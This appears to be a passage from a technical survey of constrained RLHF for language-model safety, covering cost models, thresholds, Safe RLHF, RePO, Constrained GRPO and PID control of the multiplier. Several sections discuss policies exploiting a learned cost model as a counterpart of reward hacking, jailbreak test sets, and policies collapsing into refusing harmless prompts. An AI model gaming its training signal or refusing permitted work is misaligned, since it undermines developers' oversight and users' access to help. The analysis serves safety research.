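Their replacement is a classifier that doesn't use rankings. They fine-tuned the last six layers of LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which had already had safety training, on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe. Many of the examples pair harmless content with alarming words. The classifier outputs a probability between 0 and 1. When they trained it on Safe RLHF's own training data instead, it correctly classified 97% of the same 1,000 test responses.

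The new cost model also produced a safer policy. The full method, CS-RLHF, replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty as well, but one experiment kept the multiplier and changed only the cost model. On JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts designed to get around safety training, the share of responses that human evaluators judged safe rose from 57.0% to 71.0%, and the share they judged both safe and helpful rose from 47.0% to 64.5%.

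This seems to contradict Dai and colleagues' finding that a classifier makes a worse cost model, but the comparisons differ in more than the loss. Pandit and colleagues started from a newer model with safety training and wrote their own labels. Their result suggests that a good base model and well-chosen examples can matter more than rankings, not that rankings are useless. They ran these tests themselves, and the 98% accuracy they report on held-out jailbreak data comes from only 48 examples.

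Their labels also follow a strict policy: anything that could assist malicious use counts as unsafe, whatever the user's purpose. One prompt asks how citizens in a dystopian plot could smuggle information past surveillance, and the answer suggests codes, hidden messages in art, and the Tor browser. The evaluators labelled the answer unsafe, and the classifier gave it a 99.4% probability of harm. A developer who wants to allow such answers would need different labels, even with a model that interprets meaning well.

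### Noise, drift and exploitation

Random labelling errors mostly blur the cost scale, and more data reduces their effect. Errors that annotators share are worse, because they move the boundary between safe and harmful responses. If only 40% of annotators recognize a subtle harm, the sign terms push the response towards a cost of −0.4, and the policy can produce it freely. More labels from the same people would not correct the mistake. The remedy is to have specialists relabel a sample of responses, especially those with costs near zero.

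Drift arises because the cost model learns from the responses of one policy and then scores those of another. Dai and colleagues collected data in three rounds to address this. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts to attack the latest model and added the successful ones to the data. Drift can be detected by having people label fresh responses from the current policy and checking whether the cost model is wrong more often on these than on its original test set.

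A policy can exploit the cost model by learning to give harmful responses that the model scores too low, which is the counterpart of reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes PPO runs that maximized a learned reward without a KL penalty. The score from a separate "gold" model, which stood in for the true objective, first rose and then fell. The equivalent sign for a cost model is that the measured cost keeps falling while the share of responses that people judge harmful levels off or rises.

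Pandit and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether a policy exploits its cost model. Their cost model passed 898 of 1,000 responses from the policy trained against it, and human experts judged 56 of those (6.2%) unsafe. The share was 9.2% among the responses it passed from the Safe RLHF policy, which was trained against a different cost model. Exploitation would tend to make the first figure higher than the second, so these results show no sign of it. But a policy that produces fewer harmful responses also leaves fewer for the cost model to miss, which could hide a small effect.

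## Setting the threshold

Dai and colleagues limited the average cost to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the second and third. They describe the threshold as a way to control how likely harmful responses are, but they don't explain why they chose −3. A limit below zero makes sense because an average of 0 can still include many harmful responses, which made up 40% of the total in the three-response example. It also leaves a margin for errors in the cost model. If the model scores responses two points too low on average, a measured average of −3 is really −1, which is still below zero. Safe RLHF's results don't isolate the effect of the lower limit, because the prompts, the reward model and the cost model also changed between rounds.

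For a single response, a cost of −3 means roughly that one annotator in 20 would call it harmful. An average of −3 does not mean that one response in 20 is harmful. If the safe responses have an average cost of −a and the harmful ones an average cost of b, a policy exactly at the threshold d has a harmful share of

(a + d) / (a + b)

If harmful responses score 6 and safe responses score −6, a threshold of 0 on average cost allows up to 50% of responses to be harmful, and a threshold of −3 allows up to 25%. If the policy then learns to write safe responses that score −12, the threshold of −3 allows up to 50% again. A developer therefore can't convert a limit on average cost into a share of harmful responses without measuring how the current policy's costs are distributed.

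### The range in which a threshold matters

A threshold has no effect if a policy trained only for helpfulness already meets it, and no policy can meet it if it is too low. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, measured both of these limits for Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model. Their method, LARA, does not change the model's weights. In this experiment, the model wrote 20 responses to each prompt, and LARA picked the one with the highest reward − λ × cost. For each threshold, they used 2,000 prompts to find the λ that meets it.

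| Threshold | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none | limit out of reach |

Picking the most helpful of the 20 responses gives an average cost of −3.50, so thresholds of −2 and −3 have no effect. Below −3.50, each further step requires a larger increase in λ. Moving the threshold from −4 to −4.25 almost triples λ, and moving it to −4.5 multiplies λ by another ten. At −5, no λ meets the threshold. Chittepu and colleagues used −4 in their main experiments, just before λ starts to rise steeply.

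The upper end of the range depends on how training for helpfulness changes the cost, so it can't be found by measuring only the starting model. In the three-response example, the reference model has an average cost of −0.33, which already meets a threshold of 0. Training for helpfulness alone raises the average cost to 0.91, above the threshold, so the constraint is still needed.

For a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B, Chittepu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 because its starting costs were higher than Llama's. They trained their cost models only on rankings, so zero had no special meaning, and neither −4 nor 0.8 marks an acceptable level of harm. In a Safe RLHF cost model, zero is the boundary between harmless and harmful, and an average of 0.8 would be on the harmful side. A threshold is meaningful only for one cost model and one starting policy, so a developer who replaces either has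 to set it again.

A sweep like this one also measures harm only through the cost model. Chittepu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the selected responses to 1,024 prompts, and its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness barely changed as λ went from 0 to 0.6 to 2. They suggest that GPT-4o-mini merges the two qualities, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores of the reward and cost models they used for testing. The change may also have been too small to matter, since raising λ from 0 to 0.6 lowered the average cost by only 0.6 points.

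A safer way to choose a threshold is to start from the share of harmful responses the developer can accept. The developer samples responses at several values of λ, has people label a few hundred at each value, and records the harmful share, the refusal rate and the average cost. The threshold is then the highest average cost at which the harmful share is acceptable. If the refusal rate at that threshold is too high, lowering the threshold will usually raise it further, and the developer needs a different kind of limit or a better cost model.

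### Safety compensation

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still give harmful responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of a policy whose response to one prompt has a cost of −10 and whose response to another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy meets a threshold of 0 even though the second response is harmful. They call this safety compensation. Unlike in constraint neglect, a safe response offsets a harmful one, and this can happen even if helpfulness plays no part.

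Peng and colleagues also produced the effect in training. They selected prompts on which Alpaca-7B, the model Dai and colleagues started from, had an average cost below zero even though nearly half of its responses were harmful. Training with a limit of 0 on the average cost did not make the model safer on these prompts. The theory predicts this, because λ does not rise while the policy meets the limit. On prompts where the average started above zero, the same training reduced harm, but across these experiments it typically left about a third of the responses in each batch harmful.

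Their remedy, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces the cost C with max(C, 0). A safe response then counts as zero, however negative its cost. In the two-prompt example, the costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5, so the safe response no longer offsets the harmful one. The new constraint requires the average of max(C, 0) to equal zero, which a policy can meet only if none of its responses has a positive cost.

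RePO divides each training batch according to the sign of the cost. For safe responses, the update follows the helpfulness advantage alone. For harmful responses, it follows

(helpfulness advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

The division uses costs rather than cost advantages because advantages are relative. A response with a negative cost advantage is less harmful than expected but can still be harmful.

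After each update, RePO adds the batch's average of max(C, 0), times a step size, to λ. This average is never negative, so λ never falls. Peng and colleagues therefore call λ a penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier. The theory of multipliers also doesn't apply, because Slater's condition would require a policy that brings the average of max(C, 0) below zero, and no policy can. To keep λ from growing too large, they cap it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and at 80 for Llama-3.2-3B. Once λ reaches the cap, RePO is in effect a combined reward with a fixed, heavy weight on harm. Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, it gives very safe responses no extra reward.

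### What RePO achieved

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other and balances them with a fixed weight. The average costs and the first safety rate below come from the same cost model that scored responses in training. GPT-4o produced the second safety rate on a largely different set of prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
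|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
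| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF's result on Llama-3.2-3B clearly shows safety compensation. The average cost of −6.92 is far below the threshold of 0, but the cost model rates 23% of the responses as harmful. RePO reduces that share to less than 9% without lowering the average reward.

It is less certain that max(C, 0) alone produced the improvement. Peng and colleagues argue that their comparison isolates its effect because it is the main difference between the two algorithms, but the training setups also differed. They multiplied RePO's helpfulness objective by 0.1 for Alpaca-7B and by 0.05 for Llama-3.2-3B, without scaling down the cost objective, and they list no such scaling for Safe RLHF. On Llama-3.2-3B, they also gave RePO's policy a learning rate two and a half times as high. For Alpaca-7B, they used the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues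 had released instead of training one under the same conditions. To isolate the effect of max(C, 0), an experiment would need to train with and without it and keep everything else the same.

GPT-4o rated 28% of the RePO-trained Alpaca model's responses as harmful, compared with 4% according to the cost model. Part of the gap comes from the prompts, since GPT-4o mostly judged responses to instructions about physical danger, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious requests from other datasets. Still, a limit on every response only restricts harm that the cost model detects. Most of the test prompts were also designed to provoke harmful answers, so the results don't show how often a RePO-trained policy refuses harmless requests.

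Peng and colleagues applied SACPO, which uses fixed weights, to both starting models with its published settings. The average cost was −8.32 for Alpaca-7B and 4.12 for Llama-3.2-3B, so a balance that worked for one model failed for the other. Safe RLHF met its threshold of 0 with both models.

### Limits on something other than the average cost

A developer can also limit the violation rate, the share of responses that are harmful, by giving each harmful response a cost of 1 and every other response a cost of 0. This limit is easy to state and explain, and the cost model only has to separate safe responses from harmful ones.

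In the three-response example, suppose the limit is 5%. The closed form for the best policy now lowers the score of harmful help by λ and leaves the other two responses alone, so their probabilities are in the ratio

1 : exp(1) : exp(2 − λ)

Harmful help makes up 5% of the total when λ is about 3.63. The table compares the resulting policy with the policies that other limits produce.

| Limit | Refusal | Safe help | Harmful help | Expected reward |
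|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 0 | 20% | 40% | 40% | 1.20 |
| Average cost at most −1.34 | 49% | 46% | 5% | 0.56 |
| At most 5% harmful | 26% | 69% | 5% | 0.79 |
| Costliest 5% of responses average at most 0 | 26% | 72% | 2% | 0.75 |
| No harmful responses | 27% | 73% | 0% | 0.73 |

Under a limit on the violation rate, reducing harmful help from 40% to 5% lowers the expected reward from 1.20 to 0.79. A stricter limit on the average cost achieves the same harmful share, but the reward falls to 0.56 and the policy refuses almost half the time. The cost model scores a refusal at −2 and safe help at −1, so replacing safe help with a refusal lowers the average cost even though both are safe. Both count as zero in the violation rate and in RePO's max(C, 0).

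A violation rate counts a mildly harmful response as much as a catastrophic one, while a limit on the average of max(C, 0) takes severity into account. If the limit is 0.25, the policy can give harmful responses up to 25% of the time if each has C = 1, but only up to 5% of the time if each has C = 5. This makes no difference in the three-response example, because it has only one harmful response.

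Measured violation rates are also noisy when violations are rare. Peng and colleagues used batches of 128 responses, and at a true rate of 5%, a batch that size would contain about six violations, give or take two or three. A program that adjusts λ after every batch would react mostly to chance unless it averaged the rate over many batches.

A tail limit applies only to the worst responses, for example to the average cost of the 5% with the highest costs. In the three-response example, a tail limit of 0 permits harmful help in up to 1.7% of responses, because the rest of that 5% is safe help with a cost of −1 each. Safe help can therefore still offset harm, but only within the tail. Tail limits suit cases where a few very harmful responses matter more than many slightly harmful ones. However, they depend heavily on the cost model's highest scores, which are usually based on the fewest examples.

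RAD, another 2026 method from some of the researchers behind LARA, limits the whole distribution of costs. Chittepu and colleagues explain that an average can miss rare but severe failures, so RAD requires the policy's cost distribution to dominate that of a benchmark. In its simplest form, this means the policy produces no more responses above any given cost level than the benchmark does. Very safe responses can't make up for harmful ones, because the policy has to pass at each level separately. The developer needs a benchmark with acceptable costs, and the policy is only as safe as that benchmark requires.

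### Several limits at once

A constrained problem can have several costs, but Dai and colleagues used a single one for all 14 categories of harm, so a very good record on hate speech can offset privacy violations. An overall violation rate has the same weakness, since a rate of 5% can mean that the policy responds harmfully to every prompt on one topic that makes up 5% of the prompts. Separate limits for the most serious categories prevent this.

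Some limits have nothing to do with harm. Du and colleagues mention language models for education that should avoid material a course has not yet covered, and models that must avoid certain words because of rules or laws. A limit on refusals of harmless requests is a useful addition to a limit on harm, because refusing is the easiest way for a model to stay within the harm limit.

Each limit has its own multiplier, and the policy maximizes

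reward − λ₁ × cost₁ − λ₂ × cost₂ − …

In the three-response example, the 5% limit on harmful help has a multiplier of 3.63. Adding a 10% limit on refusals raises that multiplier to 3.83 and gives refusals a multiplier of 1.14. The policy then gives safe help 85% of the time.

Whether a model can meet two limits at once depends on the prompts. Suppose that for 30% of the prompts, every response is either a refusal or harmful. A developer can limit harmful responses to 5% or refusals to 20%, but not both, because they must add up to at least 30%. Estimating the share of such prompts before training is therefore worthwhile.

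### Thresholds that no policy can meet

When no policy can meet a threshold, the average cost stays above it and every update raises λ. The dual function keeps falling as λ grows, so it has no minimum. In a training log, λ keeps climbing while the average cost levels off above the threshold. In a successful run, λ also rises early on but stops once the average cost falls to the threshold, so a rise in λ alone is not a sign of trouble.

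Thresholds that are barely feasible cause similar problems. In the three-response example, where constant refusal has a cost of −2, a threshold of −1.9 requires a λ of about 3.2, and the policy refuses 90% of the time. At −1.99, λ is about 5.6 and the refusal rate is 99%. In the last steps of the LARA sweep, λ similarly jumps from 1.66 to 17.37 while the cost falls by 0.14.

The lowest achievable cost also depends on the method. LARA only chooses among responses that a fixed model has already written, so it could not achieve −5 when none of the 20 responses to a typical prompt was safe enough. Training changes the responses themselves and may achieve lower costs from the same starting model.

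Du and colleagues use a bound on how large λ should become. It requires a policy that satisfies Slater's condition, such as one that refuses harmful requests. The right λ is then at most

(best achievable objective − that policy's objective) / (threshold − that policy's average cost)

In the three-response example with a threshold of 0, the best objective is 1.16. A policy that always refuses has an objective of −1.10, because it has no reward and a KL penalty of 1.10. Its average cost is −2. The bound is 2.26 / 2 = 1.13, well above the correct value of 0.33. As the threshold approaches −2, the denominator shrinks to zero and the bound goes to infinity.

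Nobody knows the best achievable objective for a real language model, so Du and colleagues treat the bound as a setting to tune and cap λ at twice the bound. A cap keeps an infeasible threshold from driving λ to infinity, but it also hides the infeasibility. A developer who uses a cap should therefore check whether λ stays at the cap while the cost stays above the threshold.

One quick test before training is to use the cost model to score a standard refusal for every training prompt. If the refusals' average cost is already above the threshold, the threshold is probably too low or the cost model is faulty. For example, the Safe RLHF cost model that Pandit and colleagues tested flagged even a plain refusal. With such a cost model, a threshold of 0 could be impossible to meet however safe the policy is, and raising λ would only push the policy towards odd text that happens to score well.

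### Limiting a score that stops tracking quality

Constraints can also guard against reward hacking, the subject of *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2024) by Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues. Here the constraint limits a quality score, and the threshold is the point beyond which a higher score no longer means a better response. Finding that point requires a second measure of quality that the policy is not trained on.

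Dai and colleagues looked for a similar point by hand, but they used it to select a model rather than to set a limit. They compared policy checkpoints from different steps of the same run, using human ratings on a small set of prompts together with the unified reward and cost models, and chose one that had trained enough but had not yet begun to exploit the scores. The reward at that step would be a reasonable upper limit for another run with the same reward model and starting policy.

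## Training the policy against the threshold

Safe RLHF trains the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a second critic for cost and a weight λ to PPO. Each training step updates the policy using the current λ, then updates λ according to the measured cost.

### One step of PPO-Lagrangian

In the version that Dai and colleagues use, a step runs as follows.

1. The policy writes two responses to each prompt in the batch.
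2. The reward model and the cost model score every response.
3. The training program subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and adds it to the cost, token by token, so moving away from the reference model counts against the policy in both scores.
4. One critic predicts the reward still to come and the other predicts the cost. From these predictions, the program computes a helpfulness advantage and a cost advantage for each token.
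5. The program combines the two as (helpfulness advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ).
6. PPO makes tokens with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely.
7. The program adds the new costs to a moving average and uses it to update λ.

Suppose a response has a reward of 3 when the reward critic expected 1, and a cost of 4 when the cost critic expected 1. Its helpfulness advantage is 2 and its cost advantage is 3. The combined advantage is 0.33 at λ = 0.5, which makes the response more likely, but −0.5 at λ = 1, which makes it less likely. The threshold affects the policy only through λ.

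Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the updates steady. At λ = 4, the combined advantage in the example is −2, but without the division it would be −10. The division gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), or 20% and 80% at λ = 4.

Counting the KL penalty in both scores changes the constrained problem slightly. The total penalty becomes (1 + λ)β, and dividing by 1 + λ returns it to β. The KL penalty therefore keeps its full strength as λ grows, while the weight on helpfulness shrinks. In the three-response example with β = 1, no λ can bring the average cost below −1.68, although constant refusal would give −2. With β = 0.1, the value Dai and colleagues use, the policy in the example can get very close to −2. The effect only matters when the KL penalty is strong compared with the costs.

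The published equations also clip the cost term incorrectly, which affects anyone who implements the method from them. They clip the helpfulness and cost terms separately and take the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values for both. This is right for helpfulness but wrong for cost, which training is supposed to lower. The cost term keeps lowering the probability of a harmful response without limit after it has already become much less likely, and it stops correcting a harmful response that has become much more likely. Combining the advantages first and clipping once, as in the steps above, avoids the problem.

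### How λ moves

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ:

ln λ(k+1) = ln λ(k) + α × λ(k) × J_C

J_C is the moving average of the cost minus the threshold, and α is a learning rate. If α = 0.01 and the average cost is 2 points above the threshold, a λ of 1 rises to about 1.02, and a λ of 4 rises to about 4.33. A rule that added α × J_C to λ would add 0.02 in both cases.

The extra factor of λ appears because the rule follows the slope of the penalty λ × J_C with respect to ln λ. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive, but it also makes λ change slowly when it is small and sharply when it is large. If the excess stayed at 2, λ would need about 450 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, about 40 more to reach 4, and then only 14 to pass 100. Normally λ stops rising because the cost falls as λ increases. If no policy can meet the threshold, λ keeps rising, so this rule needs a cap on λ even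 more than an additive rule does.

The moving average reduces noise between batches. If costs have a standard deviation of 6, the average of 256 responses still varies by about 0.4 from batch to batch by chance. However, a longer moving average is slower to reflect changes in the policy.

### The published settings

Dai and colleagues changed several settings between their three rounds of training.

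| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate of λ (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL weight (β) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Clipping band | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Policy learning rate | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Learning-rate schedule | cosine | constant | constant |
| Critic learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
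| Weight of imitation loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The imitation loss trains the policy to reproduce example answers from the Alpaca dataset, so that it keeps its general abilities. The program adds this loss without dividing it by 1 + λ, so the loss has more weight relative to helpfulness when λ is high. In every round, the policy sampled its responses at a temperature of 1.2, which made them more varied than sampling from its unadjusted probabilities would have.

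At the start of the first round, each point of excess cost raises λ by about 1% per update, compared with 2% in the second round and 4% in the third. Dai and colleagues tested changes to the cost model and to how the two goals are balanced, but they did not test changes to these settings, so the table is a starting point rather than a recommendation.

For the first round, they plot λ and the moving average of the cost over about 300 steps. The λ scale runs from 0 to 6 and the cost scale from 2 down to −6. They cite the plot to show that λ decreases once the policy meets the constraint. Under the update rule, λ must peak when the moving average crosses below the threshold, because J_C changes sign there. The lower end of the cost scale suggests that the average then fell well below the threshold of 0. That would be expected, since λ falls slowly. At an average cost of −5, λ needs about 15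 updates to fall from 4 to 1 and another 180 to fall to 0.1. Throughout that time, it keeps pushing the policy to be safer than the threshold requires.

Dai and colleagues also trained policies with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Even the most balanced of these policies, with weights of 1 and 2, improved on the starting model less than the policy trained with an adjustable λ. The team tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have narrowed the gap.

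### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues replaced PPO with GRPO. Their method, Constrained GRPO, limits the rate of violations. It uses indicator costs, which are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 0.01 allows one violation in a hundred.

Each constraint k has an adjustable number z_k, and the main reward has one too, z_R. A softmax turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1:

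λ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_R) + exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + …)

With two constraints and all three numbers (z_R, z_1 and z_2) equal, each signal has a weight of one third. Raising one constraint's number by 1 gives that constraint a weight of 58% and the other two signals 21% each. One constraint can therefore dominate the update if necessary, but no weight can exceed 1. With a single constraint, the weights equal PPO-Lagrangian's 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), where λ = exp(z_1 − z_R). After each batch, the program raises z_k if constraint k's violation rate is above its threshold and lowers z_k if the rate is below.

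The signal with the wider spread can dominate here too, as Ichihara and colleagues found with fixed weights. If the program first adds up the weighted signals and then standardizes the total, the effective weight of a signal is

its weight × its standard deviation / standard deviation of the total

If a reward has a standard deviation of 1, an independent cost has a standard deviation of 0.2, and each has a weight of 0.5, the total has a standard deviation of 0.51. The effective weights are therefore 0.98 for the reward and 0.20 for the cost. An adjustable weight can compensate for the imbalance, but the cost's weight has to rise to 0.83 before the two signals have equal influence.

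The distortion can also go the other way. If every response in a group earns the same reward, only the cost varies, and dividing by the spread gives the cost an effective weight of 1 even if its nominal weight is 0.01. The effective weights therefore change from group to group even though the nominal weights are fixed. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by standardizing the reward and each cost separately within the group before applying the weights.

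Separate standardization also makes a violation count for more in groups where violations are rare. If one response in a group of eight breaks a rule, that response has a standardized cost of 2.65. If four of the eight break the rule, each has a standardized cost of only 1. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their update doesn't exactly follow the original Lagrangian. The threshold keeps its meaning because the program still compares it with the raw violation rate, but the weights no longer determine how many points of reward offset a point of cost.

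### Gridworld, driving and mathematics

None of the tests of Constrained GRPO involves harmful content. They also use programmed checks instead of a learned cost model, so they don't include the cost-model errors that make a language model's harmfulness hard to constrain.

In the gridworld, an agent crosses a 10 × 10 board to reach a goal. A fifth of the squares are lava, and the agent must recharge its battery before the charge drops below 10%. Girgis and colleagues set a 1% limit on each kind of violation and trained for 512,000 episodes with five random seeds. When they combined the signals before standardizing, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the learned weights on the constraints were small. When they standardized the signals separately, the weights let the rates rise towards the 1% limit, and results varied less between seeds.

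They also tested fixed weights on lava from 0 to 1. When the signals were combined before standardization, even a weight of 0.01 almost eliminated lava visits, whereas with separate standardization, visits fell gradually as the weight rose. A weight that small probably has almost full effect in the combined case because a trained agent nearly always reaches the goal, so its reward varies little.

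The driving experiments used NAVSIM-v2, a benchmark built from real traffic scenes, and a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model that plans four seconds ahead. Three constraints required the model to avoid at-fault collisions, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each at least 99% of the time. The main reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. The overall score runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 for any scene with a serious violation.

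| Method | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes | In drivable area, real scenes | No at-fault collision, real scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 95.3% |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, separate standardization | 0.623 | 0.385 | 76.5% | 93.2% |
| Constrained GRPO, signals combined first | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% | 95.5% |
| Constrained GRPO, separate standardization | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 95.7% |
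| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% | 98.6% |

On real scenes, adjustable weights helped more than separate standardization, but both contributed. When Girgis and colleagues combined the signals before standardizing them, the drivable-area constraint received nearly all the weight and still missed its target, while progress kept improving. With separate standardization, compliance rose within about 1,000 steps. Constrained GRPO also missed the 99% targets for collisions and the drivable area on these difficult test scenes. A policy that meets a limit on its training data can still exceed it on new data.

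PPO-Lagrangian, which uses critics, caused fewer collisions and scored higher than GRPO on the synthetic scenes. This test therefore shows only that GRPO can compete without critics, not that it satisfies constraints better.

For the mathematics test, Girgis and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They rewarded short answers and set constraints on correctness, format and whether the answer was an integer.

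| Share of correct answers | 1.5B parameters | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, signals combined first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, separate standardization | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |

GDPO has no thresholds, and it treated correctness as one of several rewards, while Constrained GRPO treated it as a constraint. At 7 billion parameters, GDPO sacrificed correctness to shorten its answers to an average of 127 tokens. Constrained GRPO averaged 257 tokens, and its accuracy was 12 percentage points higher. A constraint should prevent this kind of trade, but a higher weight on correctness might also have narrowed the gap.

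A later robotics system, *SafeDojo* (2026), uses separate standardization for a robot arm that must avoid obstacles. It updates its multiplier by addition, with a threshold of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.05. If the average cost stays at 0.4, each update adds 0.01 to the multiplier, so it takes 100 updates to go from 0 to 1. *SafeDojo* also sets the KL weight to zero and uses clipping alone to keep the policy from changing too fast.

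### Reading the training log

A developer can recognize most failures by plotting λ, the average cost, the average reward and the refusal rate on harmless prompts.

| Failure | Signs in the log | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | cost swings around the threshold; λ peaks just as the cost falls through it | lower α, a shorter moving average, PID control, a stronger KL penalty |
| Slow reaction | cost stays above the threshold while λ hardly moves | higher α, higher starting λ, a proportional term |
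| λ stuck high | λ keeps climbing or sits at its cap; cost levels off above the threshold | a higher threshold, a check of the cost model, more varied responses |
| Collapse into refusal | cost is far below the threshold; reward falls; refusals of harmless prompts rise | an earlier checkpoint, a cap on λ, a limit on refusals, more harmless prompts |

Lowering α reduces oscillation but makes λ react more slowly. With Safe RLHF's logarithmic rule, one run can have both problems, since λ barely moves at 0.1 and jumps at 10. The published settings start λ at 0.5 or 1, which avoids the slowest part of the range. Oscillation matters even if the average over the whole run looks fine, because the developer releases a single checkpoint, and its safety depends on where in the cycle training stopped.

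λ can get stuck even when the threshold is within reach. With GRPO, prompts on which every response breaks the rule raise λ, but their cost advantages are zero, so the higher λ has no effect on those prompts. Logging the share of groups that contain both safe and harmful responses shows whether this is happening. If that share is low, larger groups, a higher sampling temperature or some supervised training on safe answers may help.

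Collapse into refusal is the hardest failure to reverse, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the policy writes, and a collapsed policy writes only refusals. Its average cost is far below the threshold, so λ falls, but a lower λ restores helpfulness only if the policy still writes some helpful answers. Going back to a checkpoint from before the collapse is therefore safer than waiting for λ to fall. The imitation loss in Safe RLHF offers some protection because it keeps training the policy on ordinary answers even when the policy no longer writes any.

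### PID control of λ

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the oscillation using control engineering. The usual update sets λ by adding up all past excesses over the threshold, which is called integral control. This sum keeps growing until the cost falls to the threshold, so λ is highest when it is no longer needed. λ starts to decrease only after the cost has fallen below the threshold. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds that the policy keeps changing in the meantime, so λ always lags behind.

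Stooke and colleagues add two terms, which makes the update a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. In its general form,

λ = K_I × sum of all excesses + K_P × current excess + K_D × change in the excess

with λ set to zero if the result is negative. The proportional term reacts at once to an excess, and the derivative term lowers λ when the cost is already falling.

Suppose the excesses so far add up to 60, the current one is 1, and the excess is falling by 0.5 per step. With K_I = 0.01 and no other terms, λ is 0.60 and stays there for the next two steps as the excess falls to zero. With K_P = 0.1 and K_D = 0.5 as well, λ is 0.45 and drops to 0.36 over the same two steps. λ therefore falls before the cost reaches the threshold, which reduces the overshoot.

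Stooke and colleagues reported the best results up to then on Safety Gym, a benchmark of simulated robots, and found PID control less sensitive to its settings than the usual update. But *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and a method with the plain update, even after a lot of tuning. On one task, in which a simulated car drives to a goal, the average safety cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without, while the cost that only 1% of runs exceeded was 83 with PID control and 64 without.

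Three coefficients also need more tuning than one, as *CSPO* (2026) points out, and several constraints make the tuning harder. In experiments for *LOCU* (2026), only coefficients in a narrow range, such as K_I = 0.001, kept the costs fairly stable near their limits. Changing λ for one constraint alters the policy and so the costs of the others, which a separate controller for each constraint doesn't account for.

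Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), an alternative proposed in 2026, estimates how the cost is changing for reasons other than λ and corrects for that directly. It also guides the cost to the threshold along a smooth path instead of requiring full compliance from the first step. A developer can apply the second idea without a new controller by starting with a loose threshold and tightening it during training.

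Giving each situation its own multiplier makes training more unstable. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes networks that predict a separate λ for every state and can penalize safe states that are close to dangerous ones. For a language model, a separate λ for each prompt would prevent safe answers to some prompts from offsetting unsafe answers to others, but the same flaw would probably make the model refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

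### Optimistic updates

The same oscillation occurs in a simple game where one player changes x to make x × y larger and the other changes y to make it smaller. The solution is x = y = 0, but each player responds to the other's current position, so they circle the solution. With a step size of 0.1, they go around once every 63 steps, and after 100 steps they are 64% further from the solution than at the start. Li and colleagues use a general version of this game to explain why training with λ may not settle down. Standard theory guarantees only that the average over all steps approaches the solution, which is little help to a developer who deploys the last policy.

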